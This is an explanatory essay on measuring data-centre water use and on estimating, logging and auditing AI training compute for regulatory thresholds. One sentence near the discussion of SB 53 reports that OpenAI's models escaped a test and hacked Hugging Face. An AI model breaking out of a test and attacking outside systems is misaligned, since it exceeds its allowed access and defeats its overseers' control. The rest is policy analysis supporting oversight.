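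Failing to reply is a misdemeanour with a maximum fine of $500. The board must leave prosecution to local district attorneys, according to Inside Climate News' *There's No Comprehensive Mailing List for All Texas Data Center Operators*. After reminders and direct messages, about 100 of the 341 sites had replied by 26 August 2026.

Some operators may never have received the survey. Texas has no complete list of data-centre operators and their addresses, so officials cannot tell whether an operator ignored the survey or the survey went to the wrong address. New South Wales had the opposite problem, because its register listed many pumps that did not exist.

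The board also worked with the Public Utility Commission, which regulates electricity, on a separate voluntary survey that state lawmakers had ordered. By the end of May 2026, 28 companies had answered for 92 sites, including some that mine cryptocurrency. One legislator called the participation "pretty pathetic". The agencies reopened the survey for ten days in July and ended up with 155 responses, about three-quarters of them from data centres. Only 81 sites reported their total water intake, which came to nearly 1.3 billion gallons (4.9 million cubic metres).

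When a user does not reply, the board estimates the user's consumption from other information, such as past use. Temple McKinnon, who directs the board's water supply planning, calls this "forensic accounting". This method works poorly for a new site because it has no past use.

Averages are as unreliable for data centres' water use as they are for gas leaks, because a few sites use most of the water. Cooley and Shimabuku (2026), in *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?*, collected figures for 65 large data centres around the world. The median site used 44 million gallons a year, but the average was 159 million and the largest site used 1.41 billion. If the largest site had not replied and a planner had assigned it the average of the other 64, the estimate would have been about 139 million gallons, a tenth of the true amount.

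Operators told the Texas agencies they were worried about confidentiality. They may also fear that a high figure will strengthen opposition to new sites. A $500 fine that may never be imposed does little to outweigh these concerns. Senators discussed requiring a response before a site could connect to the water supply, which would be a much stronger incentive but would have less effect on sites already connected. For those, the board could set a default value, such as the largest volume the site's pipe could deliver, and the operator could easily replace it with a meter reading.

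### What operators record

A low response rate does not show whether operators lack the figure or are withholding it. The Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centres, found in its 2025 survey that operators were collecting less data on their resource use and carbon emissions. It suggested that many had lost interest during the rush to build AI sites, partly because the data could make them look bad. Its *Data center operators gather sustainability data, but quietly* (2026) reports that operators still gather such data but do not publicise it.

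In England, the trade association techUK worked with the Environment Agency, the government's environmental regulator, to survey data centre operators. ITPro's *Majority of English data centers use less water* reported techUK's conclusion that data centres are "not intensive water users". Of the commercial sites in the survey, 64 percent used less than 10,000 cubic metres a year, 4 percent used more than 100,000, and 51 percent had cooling systems that needed no water.

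These percentages count sites, so they are a poor guide to total water use. In a hypothetical group of 100 sites, 64 might use 5,000 cubic metres each, 32 might use 40,000 and 4 might use 200,000. The 64 small users would account for 13 percent of the water and the 4 large ones for 33 percent. techUK also represents the companies that answered the survey.

ITPro reports that 89 percent of operators said they no longer needed to monitor water because they had closed-loop systems, which recirculate the same liquid. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 51 percent that had waterless cooling. A closed loop can also leak, and an operator without a meter might not notice how much water it was adding to the loop. techUK itself recommended that the industry do more to measure and report its water use.

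### Disclosure laws in California and the European Union

In 2025, California's legislature passed AB 93, a bill that would have required data centre operators to report their water use to their water supplier when they applied for or renewed a business licence or permit. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying he was "reluctant to impose rigid reporting requirements about operational details" without understanding the effect on businesses and consumers. The bill would have accepted either actual or estimated use, according to LAist's *Data centers are guzzling California's water. We have no idea how much*, so an operator could have complied without reading a meter.

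The bill's author, Diane Papan, introduced two more bills in 2026. One largely repeated AB 93 but added reports to the city and county. The other would have prevented local governments from approving a new or expanded data centre until the developer disclosed its water plans. Both passed an important stage in the legislature despite strong opposition from the technology industry.

Data centres in the European Union whose computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts must already report their energy and water use each year to a European database. But the German Marshall Fund's *Water and the AI Infrastructure Boom* explains that the 2024 legislation makes all information about individual sites confidential, to protect competitiveness. The public sees only combined totals. Several legal experts have argued that this confidentiality conflicts with the Aarhus Convention, a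 treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information.

Operators argue that competitors could use the figures to work out how a site runs. This may be true of hourly data, but one yearly volume seems much less revealing. A combined total is also of little use to a town that wants to know whether its water supply can support another data centre.

### Water used on site and at power plants

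A site's water meter does not record the water used to generate its electricity. Many coal, gas and nuclear plants use large amounts of water for cooling, while wind turbines and solar panels use very little. Cooley and Shimabuku cite estimates that a data centre's indirect consumption, mainly at power plants and chip factories, is 2.4 to 12 times its consumption on site.

The water used to generate a site's electricity has to be calculated by multiplying the site's electricity use by an average amount of water per kilowatt-hour, the equivalent of an emission factor. A meter measures the electricity use, but the average depends on which power plants supplied the site.

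A law that covers only on-site water could therefore reward operators for moving water use elsewhere. Suppose a site replaces evaporative cooling with a closed loop and saves 30 ML a year, but the new system needs another 10 million kilowatt-hours. If generating each kilowatt-hour consumes 2 litres, power plants use an extra 20 ML and the total saving is only 10 ML. The change could still help a dry town whose electricity comes from a wetter region. A combined figure would hide this benefit, so a reporting rule should list on-site and power-plant water separately.

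Even on site, "water use" can mean two things. Withdrawal is the water a site takes in, and consumption is the part that does not return to the source, usually because it evaporates. A typical site in Cooley and Shimabuku's data consumed 74 percent of what it withdrew. A meter on the supply pipe records only withdrawal, so an operator also has to measure the water it discharges to calculate consumption. Only 36 of the 65 sites had figures for both withdrawal and consumption.

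### The water company's meter

Most of the water that data centres withdraw is probably already metered. About 76 percent of the water in Cooley and Shimabuku's data was drinking water, and the data centres' main source was municipal systems. The share was similar in the Texas voluntary survey. A utility that charges by volume has a meter at the site, and both the utility and the operator see the readings.

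The main problem with data centres' water use is a lack of disclosure. Companies often ask utilities and local governments to sign non-disclosure agreements, according to the German Marshall Fund. When researchers at Santa Clara University asked California water providers for data on the areas where data centres cluster, none replied.

Texas could get many of the figures without relying on the operators. The Water Development Board already surveys more than 4,700 municipal water systems, so it could require each one to list its data-centre customers and their metered volumes. Utilities have their customers' billing addresses, so this would also give the state much of the mailing list it lacks. A utility might overlook a small data centre inside an office building, but is unlikely to miss one that uses a billion gallons a year.

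However, a monthly water bill does not show a data centre's peak daily use, which the utility needs to know to size its pipes and pumps. A data centre can use 3 to 30 times as much water on its peak day as on an average day, because it needs more cooling in hot weather. Where several companies rent space in one building, a shared meter cannot show how much water each company's computers required. Some older utilities lack adequate meters.

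A data centre that pumps from its own well gets no water bill, so its operator may know no more about its water use than a farmer without a meter. A disclosure law that accepted estimates, as AB 93 would have done, would not produce a measured value for that site unless the operator installed a meter.

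## Estimating the computation used to train an AI model

An AI developer has to calculate how many operations it used to train a model, whereas a data centre can read its water use from a meter. The developer's estimate is usually less accurate than an estimate of carbon dioxide emissions based on fuel bills, because one of the inputs is hard to measure and developers can disagree about which computation to count.

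### Two formulas

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the document that also covers modified models, describes two ways to calculate training compute. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, and H is a chip's theoretical peak speed in FLOP per second. U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve. Chips fall well short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

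Chip logs and cloud bills can supply N and L, and the manufacturer publishes H, but utilisation is harder to determine. In one of the European Commission's examples, a developer trained a small model for 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip with a peak of 989 trillion operations (989 TFLOP) per second. The Commission assumed a utilisation of 50 percent and got 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. If the true utilisation was 35 percent, the correct figure would be 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

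The other formula starts from the model's architecture:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model. D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, that the model processes during training, and repeated text counts each time. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more operations per parameter to calculate how to adjust the model. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

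This shortcut works for dense models, which use every parameter on every token, but many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 100 billion of them per token, and trains on 17 trillion tokens. The correct total is about 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but putting all the parameters into the formula would give 1.02 × 10²⁶. The developer knows how many parameters the model uses per token, but an outsider may not.

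The precision of the arithmetic can cause a similar mistake in the hardware formula. Chips like the H100 can do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer that trained in 8-bit but entered the chip's 16-bit peak speed in the formula, with the same utilisation, would report about half the true total.

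### One run on either side of the threshold

Suppose a developer uses 5,000 H100s for 60 days, or 5,184,000 seconds. At 40 percent utilisation, the total is

5,000 × 5,184,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This total is just above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. At 30 percent utilisation it would be 7.7 × 10²⁴, below the threshold. The total reaches the threshold at about 39 percent utilisation, so the developer's legal duties depend on a number that it may have assumed.

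The Commission lets developers use any method, as long as in their "best judgement" the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. Developers should also document their assumptions and the uncertainty.

Suppose the chips in this example ran at 40 percent, but the developer assumed 32 percent and reported 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The margin around that figure runs from 5.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.07 × 10²⁵, which includes the true total. The estimate is therefore acceptable, even though it is below the threshold and the true total is above it. If the developer had assumed 30 percent, the true total would have fallen just outside the margin.

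More generally, any estimate between 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵ leaves it uncertain whether the true total is above the threshold. "Best judgement" should stop a developer from deliberately choosing a low figure, but an inspector would have to show that the developer did not believe it. The Commission could instead compare the threshold with the highest true total consistent with the estimate, just as US power plants must enter high values for long gaps in their data. If the estimates were as accurate as they should be, this would catch every run whose true total exceeded 10²⁵, along with some smaller runs.

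### How far the methods disagree

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 pairs of estimates collected by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI. The results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so a difference of about a factor of two was not unusual. A developer with its own logs can probably estimate more accurately.

Under the Commission's definition, an estimate is within the margin if it differs from the true value by no more than 30 percent. Two estimates of the same training run can therefore both be within the margin only if the larger is at most 1.3/0.7, or about 1.86, times the smaller. If one method gives 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the other gives twice that, 1.6 × 10²⁵, at least one of them is outside the margin.

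Part of the disagreement may come from repeated work. To save memory, developers often have the chips discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. This can add about two operations per parameter per token, raising the total by a third, from 6 × P × D to 8 × P × D. The Commission lets developers leave out this work, but a hardware estimate will include it if the utilisation figure covers everything the chips did.

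Erben and colleagues proposed that developers report both estimates and that regulators compare their geometric mean with the threshold. For 8 × 10²⁴ and 1.6 × 10²⁵, the geometric mean is 1.13 × 10²⁵, so the model would be covered. A large gap between the two would also give the regulator a reason to look more closely. But this works only if the estimates are independent. Engineers often calculate utilisation by dividing 6 × P × D by what the chips could have done at peak speed. Putting that utilisation into the hardware formula returns the architecture-based answer, so the two estimates agree whether or not they are right.

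Erben and colleagues think that an error of a factor of two does little harm, because thresholds are meant to separate models whose compute differs by a factor of ten. This is reasonable for a model at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but less reassuring for a developer planning a run close to the 10²⁵ threshold, who can choose the run's size and the estimation method with the threshold in mind.

### What counts as training

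The AI Act's threshold applies to cumulative training compute, which includes computation meant to improve the model before its release. Under the Commission's guidelines, for example, developers must count all computation that directly updates the model's parameters, in later stages of training as well as the first. If they merge several trained models into one, they add up the computation for all of them.

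Developers must also count the computation used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text written by an AI model, unless the data are public. This includes text they throw away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the computation used to generate all 100.

In their estimates, developers can leave out safety tests, experiments that only teach the staff something, and failed experiments in generating data. They can also leave out the training of auxiliary models that score another model's answers, and of a parent model used in distillation, where a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one.

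In a hypothetical example, a parent model with 400 billion parameters generates 5 trillion tokens of text. Each token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter, so generating the text requires about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer keeps a fifth of the text to train a smaller model and does not publish any of the text.

| Computation | FLOP | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the smaller model | 7.0 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
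| Generating the text it kept | 0.8 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Generating the text it discarded | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Failed experiments | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Training the parent model | 36 × 10²⁴ | No |

The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. Without the discarded text it would be 7.8 × 10²⁴, and if everything counted it would be 4.9 × 10²⁵. A developer that kept logs only of the main training run would report 7 × 10²⁴.

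The treatment of discarded text gives developers a reason to label batches of generated text as failed experiments. The whole batch counts if a developer uses a tenth of it, but nothing counts if the developer uses none of it and calls it a failed experiment. A regulator would need records of what happened to each batch to tell whether the label was honest.

Leaving out the computation used to train the parent model avoids counting it again for every small model trained to imitate the parent. However, a small model may gain much of the parent's ability, so counting only the small model's own training computation can make it look less capable than it is.

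Generating training data can take far more computation than training on it. According to Erben and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and about 10¹¹ FLOP to train on it. Leaving out the games would have reduced its total more than 500-fold. Erben and colleagues would count the games because the moves depended on the state of the model at the time, but would generally exclude text that could be reused to train other models. The Commission's rule is stricter because it includes reusable text that the developer keeps private.

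### When a developer knows it will cross

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that a model will meet it. A developer has to reserve thousands of chips and commit a lot of money to train a large model, so Erben and colleagues think it will usually know that the model will meet the threshold one to three weeks before the main run begins. They suggest a first notification once the developer has decided how much computing to use, followed by fuller reports when training ends and when the model is final.

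If a run is near the threshold, the developer may learn only after training starts that it will cross it. Suppose the company with 5,000 chips expects a utilisation of 38 percent, which would give 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. After a week, it finds from its logs that utilisation is 40 percent. It can then project a total of 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP and should notify the Commission within two weeks, although the run will not pass 10²⁵ until day 59. If the company had already used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate private synthetic data for the model, it would have known before the run started that the total would exceed the threshold.

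Later stages of training make the date harder to predict. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on example answers added only about 1 percent to the compute used for the initial training of Meta's Llama 3 405B. DeepSeek reportedly used about 20 percent of R1's compute on later training to improve the model's reasoning. If a model's initial training took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later stages make up 20 percent of the total, the total is 1.13 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer might not decide to do that much later training until it has seen how the model performs.

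### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. The disclosure showed how far outside estimates can exceed a developer's own figures. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the compute figure to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer.

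Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from public information, had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, using 8-bit arithmetic. He had relied partly on the cost of running the models for customers, which required guesses about their size and utilisation. In a reply to backslashN, he halved his estimate of the chips involved, from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to 25,000, and now thought that Anthropic had used 16-bit arithmetic. He also noted that "most" allows exceptions, and thought the largest Claude models had probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP.

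A company's total spending is a poor guide to the compute used to train any one model. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending was quadrupling each year. Besides training, that money paid for research and for running models for customers.

### What the disclosure means for laws set at 10²⁶

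California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold.

A company becomes a "frontier developer" under SB 53 when it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. But its main duties concern only its frontier models. For example, it must publish a transparency report when it releases a new one, and tell the state about critical safety incidents involving them. If Anthropic has one model above the threshold, the law covers the company, but most of the Claude models it released in 2026 would not trigger either duty.

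The definition in California's SB 53 does not mention synthetic data. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on training a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ on generating private text to train it on. The total under the European guidelines is 1.1 × 10²⁶, but in California the developer could argue that it is only 8 × 10²⁵. SB 53 also has no formula for calculating compute and no permitted margin of error.

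In 2025, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They thought 10²⁵ would cover too many older ones. This advice looks worse given Anthropic's figures, because the higher threshold would have missed some of the models regulators most wanted to examine.

Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for models from large developers, IT之家 reports. McCandlish said this threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. OpenAI originally opposed SB 53. It asked California to strengthen the law after its own models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

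David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP could burden smaller developers and help their richer competitors. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he estimated that leading models are trained with roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold. Anthropic's disclosure a few days later suggests that some leading models are much closer to the proposed threshold than he thought. His concern about cost is still reasonable, but a law could address much of it by exempting companies with low revenue.

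### Compute as a stand-in for capability

The case for using compute rests partly on scaling laws, statistical relationships between the computation used in training and a model's performance. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models in which larger training runs generally produced better predictions of text. Compute figures are also available before a model is released, and compute is hard to reduce without losing performance, at least for a developer that already uses the best methods it knows.

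Training compute predicts a model's average performance across many tasks much better than its performance on any one task. Erben and colleagues describe a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 45 to 68 percent after specialised training that added only about 2 percent to its compute. A regulator worried about one dangerous skill could therefore learn little from total training compute.

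Better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Nesov guesses that improvements in 2026 were worth about a threefold increase in compute. If a model needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP before those improvements, a developer could afterwards build an equally capable one with about 10²⁶. A threshold fixed just above 10²⁶ would cover the old model but not the new one.

Some gains now also come after the initial training. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that AI laws largely assumed larger initial training runs would produce more capable models, just as companies were turning to other methods. One is to let a model do more computation while it works on a user's question, which can improve its answers without adding to the model's training compute.

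These objections are stronger against using compute as the only test than against using it to decide which models to examine first. The EU allows for some mistakes in both directions. Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP can rebut the presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk. That power is less useful if regulators never learn that a capable model below the threshold exists. The Commission also uses 10²³ FLOP as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose, but would exclude one that used 10²⁴ FLOP and could only transcribe speech.

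### Pretraining loss as an alternative

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers compare their models by how well they predict text. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this ability underlies most of what modern AI can do. Developers build it in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training.

To test it, they give the model text that it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the loss is

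loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

A lower loss is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 40 percent would have a loss of 0.92, and at 50 percent the loss would be 0.69. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, expresses the same result.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed that laboratories agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

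Loss is easier to measure than compute. A developer measures it by running a test, without having to estimate utilisation or decide how to treat discarded data. Loss also accounts for improvements in training methods. If a laboratory learns to pretrain an equally good model with a third of the compute, the loss stays the same while the compute total falls by two-thirds.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. First, loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Second, developers can change the number by altering the training or the format of the test. Third, a limit on loss would encourage developers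 to use more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

The figures that oaoage reports for OpenAI's models support the first of these objections. The last column is an index of general capability that Anthropic calculates:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four, but o1 and o3, which had extra training in reasoning, scored higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, while their index scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

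Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to estimate how much a limit on loss would slow progress. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights and equal loss, capability still rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent). If the same were true of the leading companies, a limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that it would be, and companies that could no longer improve pretraining would presumably put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

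Laboratories also cannot yet compare their numbers directly. Each tests its models on its own private code, as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) explains. Some code is more repetitive and easier to predict, so the same model could have a loss of 0.75 at one company and 0.85 at another. A common limit of 0.80 would stop the model at one company and allow it at the other. Kaplan thinks only the rates of improvement are comparable for now.

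Even using the same test file would not solve this, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, lists this among the obstacles to regulating by loss, though he considers the measure highly useful. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, and the sum of −ln p over the file is 240 for both. If one model divides the file into 240 tokens and the other into 300, their losses are 1.00 and 0.80. Dividing the sum by the number of characters instead would give both models the same score.

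Companies could agree on a common file and report loss per character. They would have to keep the file out of their training data, because a model trained on it would predict it unusually well. Using private code reduces that risk, so it is a good choice for a company's own research. For a common limit, an outside body could keep the file secret and run the test itself, but companies would have to give it access to unreleased models.

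## Recording and checking AI computation as it is used

A developer that waits until a model is complete has to reconstruct its training compute from whatever records it kept. It could instead log each job as it runs. Such logs usually count GPU-hours, and one GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. Five thousand chips running for 60 days use 7.2 million GPU-hours whether they reach 30 or 40 percent of their peak speed. Converting GPU-hours to FLOP does require that percentage, called utilisation, so a log kept for a law with a compute threshold should also record the speed that the chips sustained.

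*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log all their computing and publish how they divide it among purposes. An outside auditor would check the figures. Dean and Larsen belong to the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants companies to slow the development of more capable AI. The public could trust a company's promise to slow down only if someone could check how the company was using its chips.

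Their colleague Eli Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* why such a log has to cover more than large training runs. If a rule delayed only those runs, researchers could keep improving their methods with smaller experiments, then apply all the improvements at once in the next large run.

### Logging every job

Each entry in the proposed log has the chip type, the time and the number of GPU-hours. The other details depend on the type of work:

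| Type of work | Who ran it | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development (R&D) | The job's owner | Code and datasets; any jobs or AI agents it started; the agent that started it |
| Serving customers | The customer's account or access key | Model; number of tokens; transcript; whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal use of AI models | The access key | The same, plus any research jobs launched |
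| Monitoring for misuse and other problems | The job's owner | Model; number of tokens; transcript; the work it monitors |

The links between jobs matter because AI agents now start many jobs themselves. An auditor who finds an unexplained experiment can follow the links back to the agent that started it, and then to a person.

Some customers have contracts that forbid the company to keep their text. For those customers, the log records only the model used and the number of tokens. An auditor could see how much computing a customer used but would find it much harder to tell what the customer used it for.

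The log also has no field for the model that an R&D job helped to build. An inspector applying the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP needs the total for one model, so a regulator that adopted this design would have to add that field. Otherwise the inspector would have to work out from the code and datasets which jobs contributed to the same model.

### Converting chips to one unit

Large developers use several kinds of chip, and a new chip does more work in an hour than an old one. Dean and Larsen would convert every chip's hours into a common unit, such as equivalent hours on an H100.

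The conversion ratio can change the published shares considerably. Suppose a company uses 100,000 hours of a new chip for research and 200,000 hours of H100s for serving customers. If it counts each hour on the new chip as 2.5 H100 hours, research accounts for 250,000 of 450,000 H100-equivalent hours, or 56 percent. At a ratio of 2, research accounts for 50 percent. Both ratios may be defensible, because a new chip can be 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at one task and twice as fast at another. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish their ratios, which would at least let outsiders redo the calculation.

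### Sorting the work and estimating idle chips

AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that do not. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it has any such effect, even if it also makes AI safer. They admit that a precise definition is hard to write. Westover and Sheffield, who drafted a fuller definition, would also rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI progress. They treat activities that need little computing as negligible.

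Westover and Sheffield rejected the simplest definition of capabilities work, which would count everything an AI company does, because they want companies to be free to use computing for safety research and for serving customers. They would consider dropping their own definition's exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development if auditors found that definition too hard to apply.

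The last step is to estimate how much computing capacity went unused because chips were spare, out of service or newly delivered. A company could calculate this by subtracting the chip-hours in its log from the total chip-hours for all its chips over the period. But a job missing from the log would then look like idle time, so an auditor needs other evidence that the chips were idle.

In an invented example of the result from Dean and Larsen, capabilities R&D takes 64 percent of a company's computing, and customer use that later feeds into training takes another 2 percent. Other customer use takes 19 percent, classifiers that look for misuse take 4, other R&D takes 4, and 7 percent is idle. In their example of a slowdown, the capabilities total falls from 66 to 20 percent, and most of the freed computing goes to customers.

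### Anthropic's figures for one week

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI R&D computing went to safety research. From 13 to 20 July, the share was about 6 percent overall and about 12 percent for R&D led by AI systems, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

Anthropic considers these shares conservative because it left out work that improves both safety and capabilities, and the computing for its safety classifiers. It also noted that safety research often needs less computing than training a frontier model, so the share of computing understates the effort. Excluding work that serves both purposes could lower the share considerably. If such work used another 10 percent of R&D computing, an equally honest company with a looser definition could report 16 percent.

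Small sorting errors can also distort a small category. If the classifier had mislabeled 2 percent of the other R&D computing as safety, the reported share would have been 7.9 percent instead of 6, nearly a third too high. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, states that an outside check would require Anthropic to publish its category definitions with the figures and someone to rerun its classifier on a random sample of the work. Rerunning the same classifier would reveal altered results but not the classifier's own mistakes, so people should also sort part of the sample by hand.

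One week is a short period to measure when a company's computing needs rise and fall with large training runs. Suppose safety research uses 6 units of computing every week, and other R&D uses 94 during a large run and 44 between runs. The safety share is then 6 percent during a run and 12 percent between runs. A company that could choose which week to publish could double its reported share without changing its research. Publishing every two weeks, as Dean and Larsen suggest, would remove that choice.

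Anthropic reported in its IPO filing that it spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, mostly on R&D, and estimated that less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). If R&D took about two-thirds of Anthropic's computing, safety research took about 4 percent of the total, as in Dean and Larsen's example.

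Anthropic described compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). This is reasonable for the number of chips and hours, but less convincing for the 6 percent figure, which depends on judging what each job was for.

### Publishing and auditing the figures

Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, each report would explain the company's method, estimate its error rate and list discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that are not capabilities research. The company would choose these at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the computing it used.

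If 10 percent of the computing in this group really went to capabilities research, the chance that all 30 selected projects were correctly labelled would be about 0.9³⁰, or 4 percent. If only 1 percent did, the chance would be 74 percent. Frequent reports would help detect such small amounts, since 26 reports a year would cover 780 selections. But readers would have to recognise mislabelled work from the company's own description.

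Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures in places where false statements have consequences. They would begin with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. They expect a chief executive and board who could be liable for errors to check the figures more carefully.

Even so, Dean and Larsen think their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to evade a limit on research. They are especially worried about work done on computers outside the log and about capabilities research labelled as something else. Both can happen without an explicit plan to deceive, as staff look for ways around a limit. They would therefore require each company to state specifically that it was doing neither. Lifland similarly divides the auditor's task into checking that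 the computing they can see matches the claimed allocation and checking that there is no other computing.

Dean and Larsen argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried hard to evade the system. If that means 6 percent of a company's total computing, a company that reported using 15 percent for capabilities research might really be using 21 percent. The error would also be larger than the 4 percent used for other R&D in their example. An auditor could still tell whether a company had cut capabilities research from 66 percent to 20 percent, but could not reliably enforce a cap to within a few percentage points.

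The 6 percent figure is a prediction about a system that no company has yet tried. A trial at one willing company could test it, much as the EPA tested flow monitors in the field before setting limits for them. Larsen and Dean (2026) write in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, on the AI Futures Project blog, that they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, but this estimate is also rough.

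### Electricity as a check

Outsiders can check a log against evidence that the company did not produce. Erben and colleagues suggest using the energy consumed during training to calculate how many hours the chips ran.

Consider the example of 5,000 H100s running for 60 days, or 1,440 hours. Nvidia rates the chip at up to 700 watts. Servers, network equipment and cooling need power too, so assume that each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts in total. The site then uses

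5,000 × 1,440 × 1.4 = 10.08 million kilowatt-hours

An inspector who has only the electricity reading can reverse the calculation. Dividing by 1.4 gives 7.2 million GPU-hours, and at 40 percent utilisation that is about 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But the inspector may not know either the power per chip or the utilisation exactly:

| Assumed power per chip | GPU-hours | FLOP at 30% utilisation | FLOP at 40% utilisation |
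|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 kW | 8.4 million | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.20 × 10²⁵ |
| 1.4 kW | 7.2 million | 7.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.03 × 10²⁵ |
| 1.6 kW | 6.3 million | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 9.0 × 10²⁴ |

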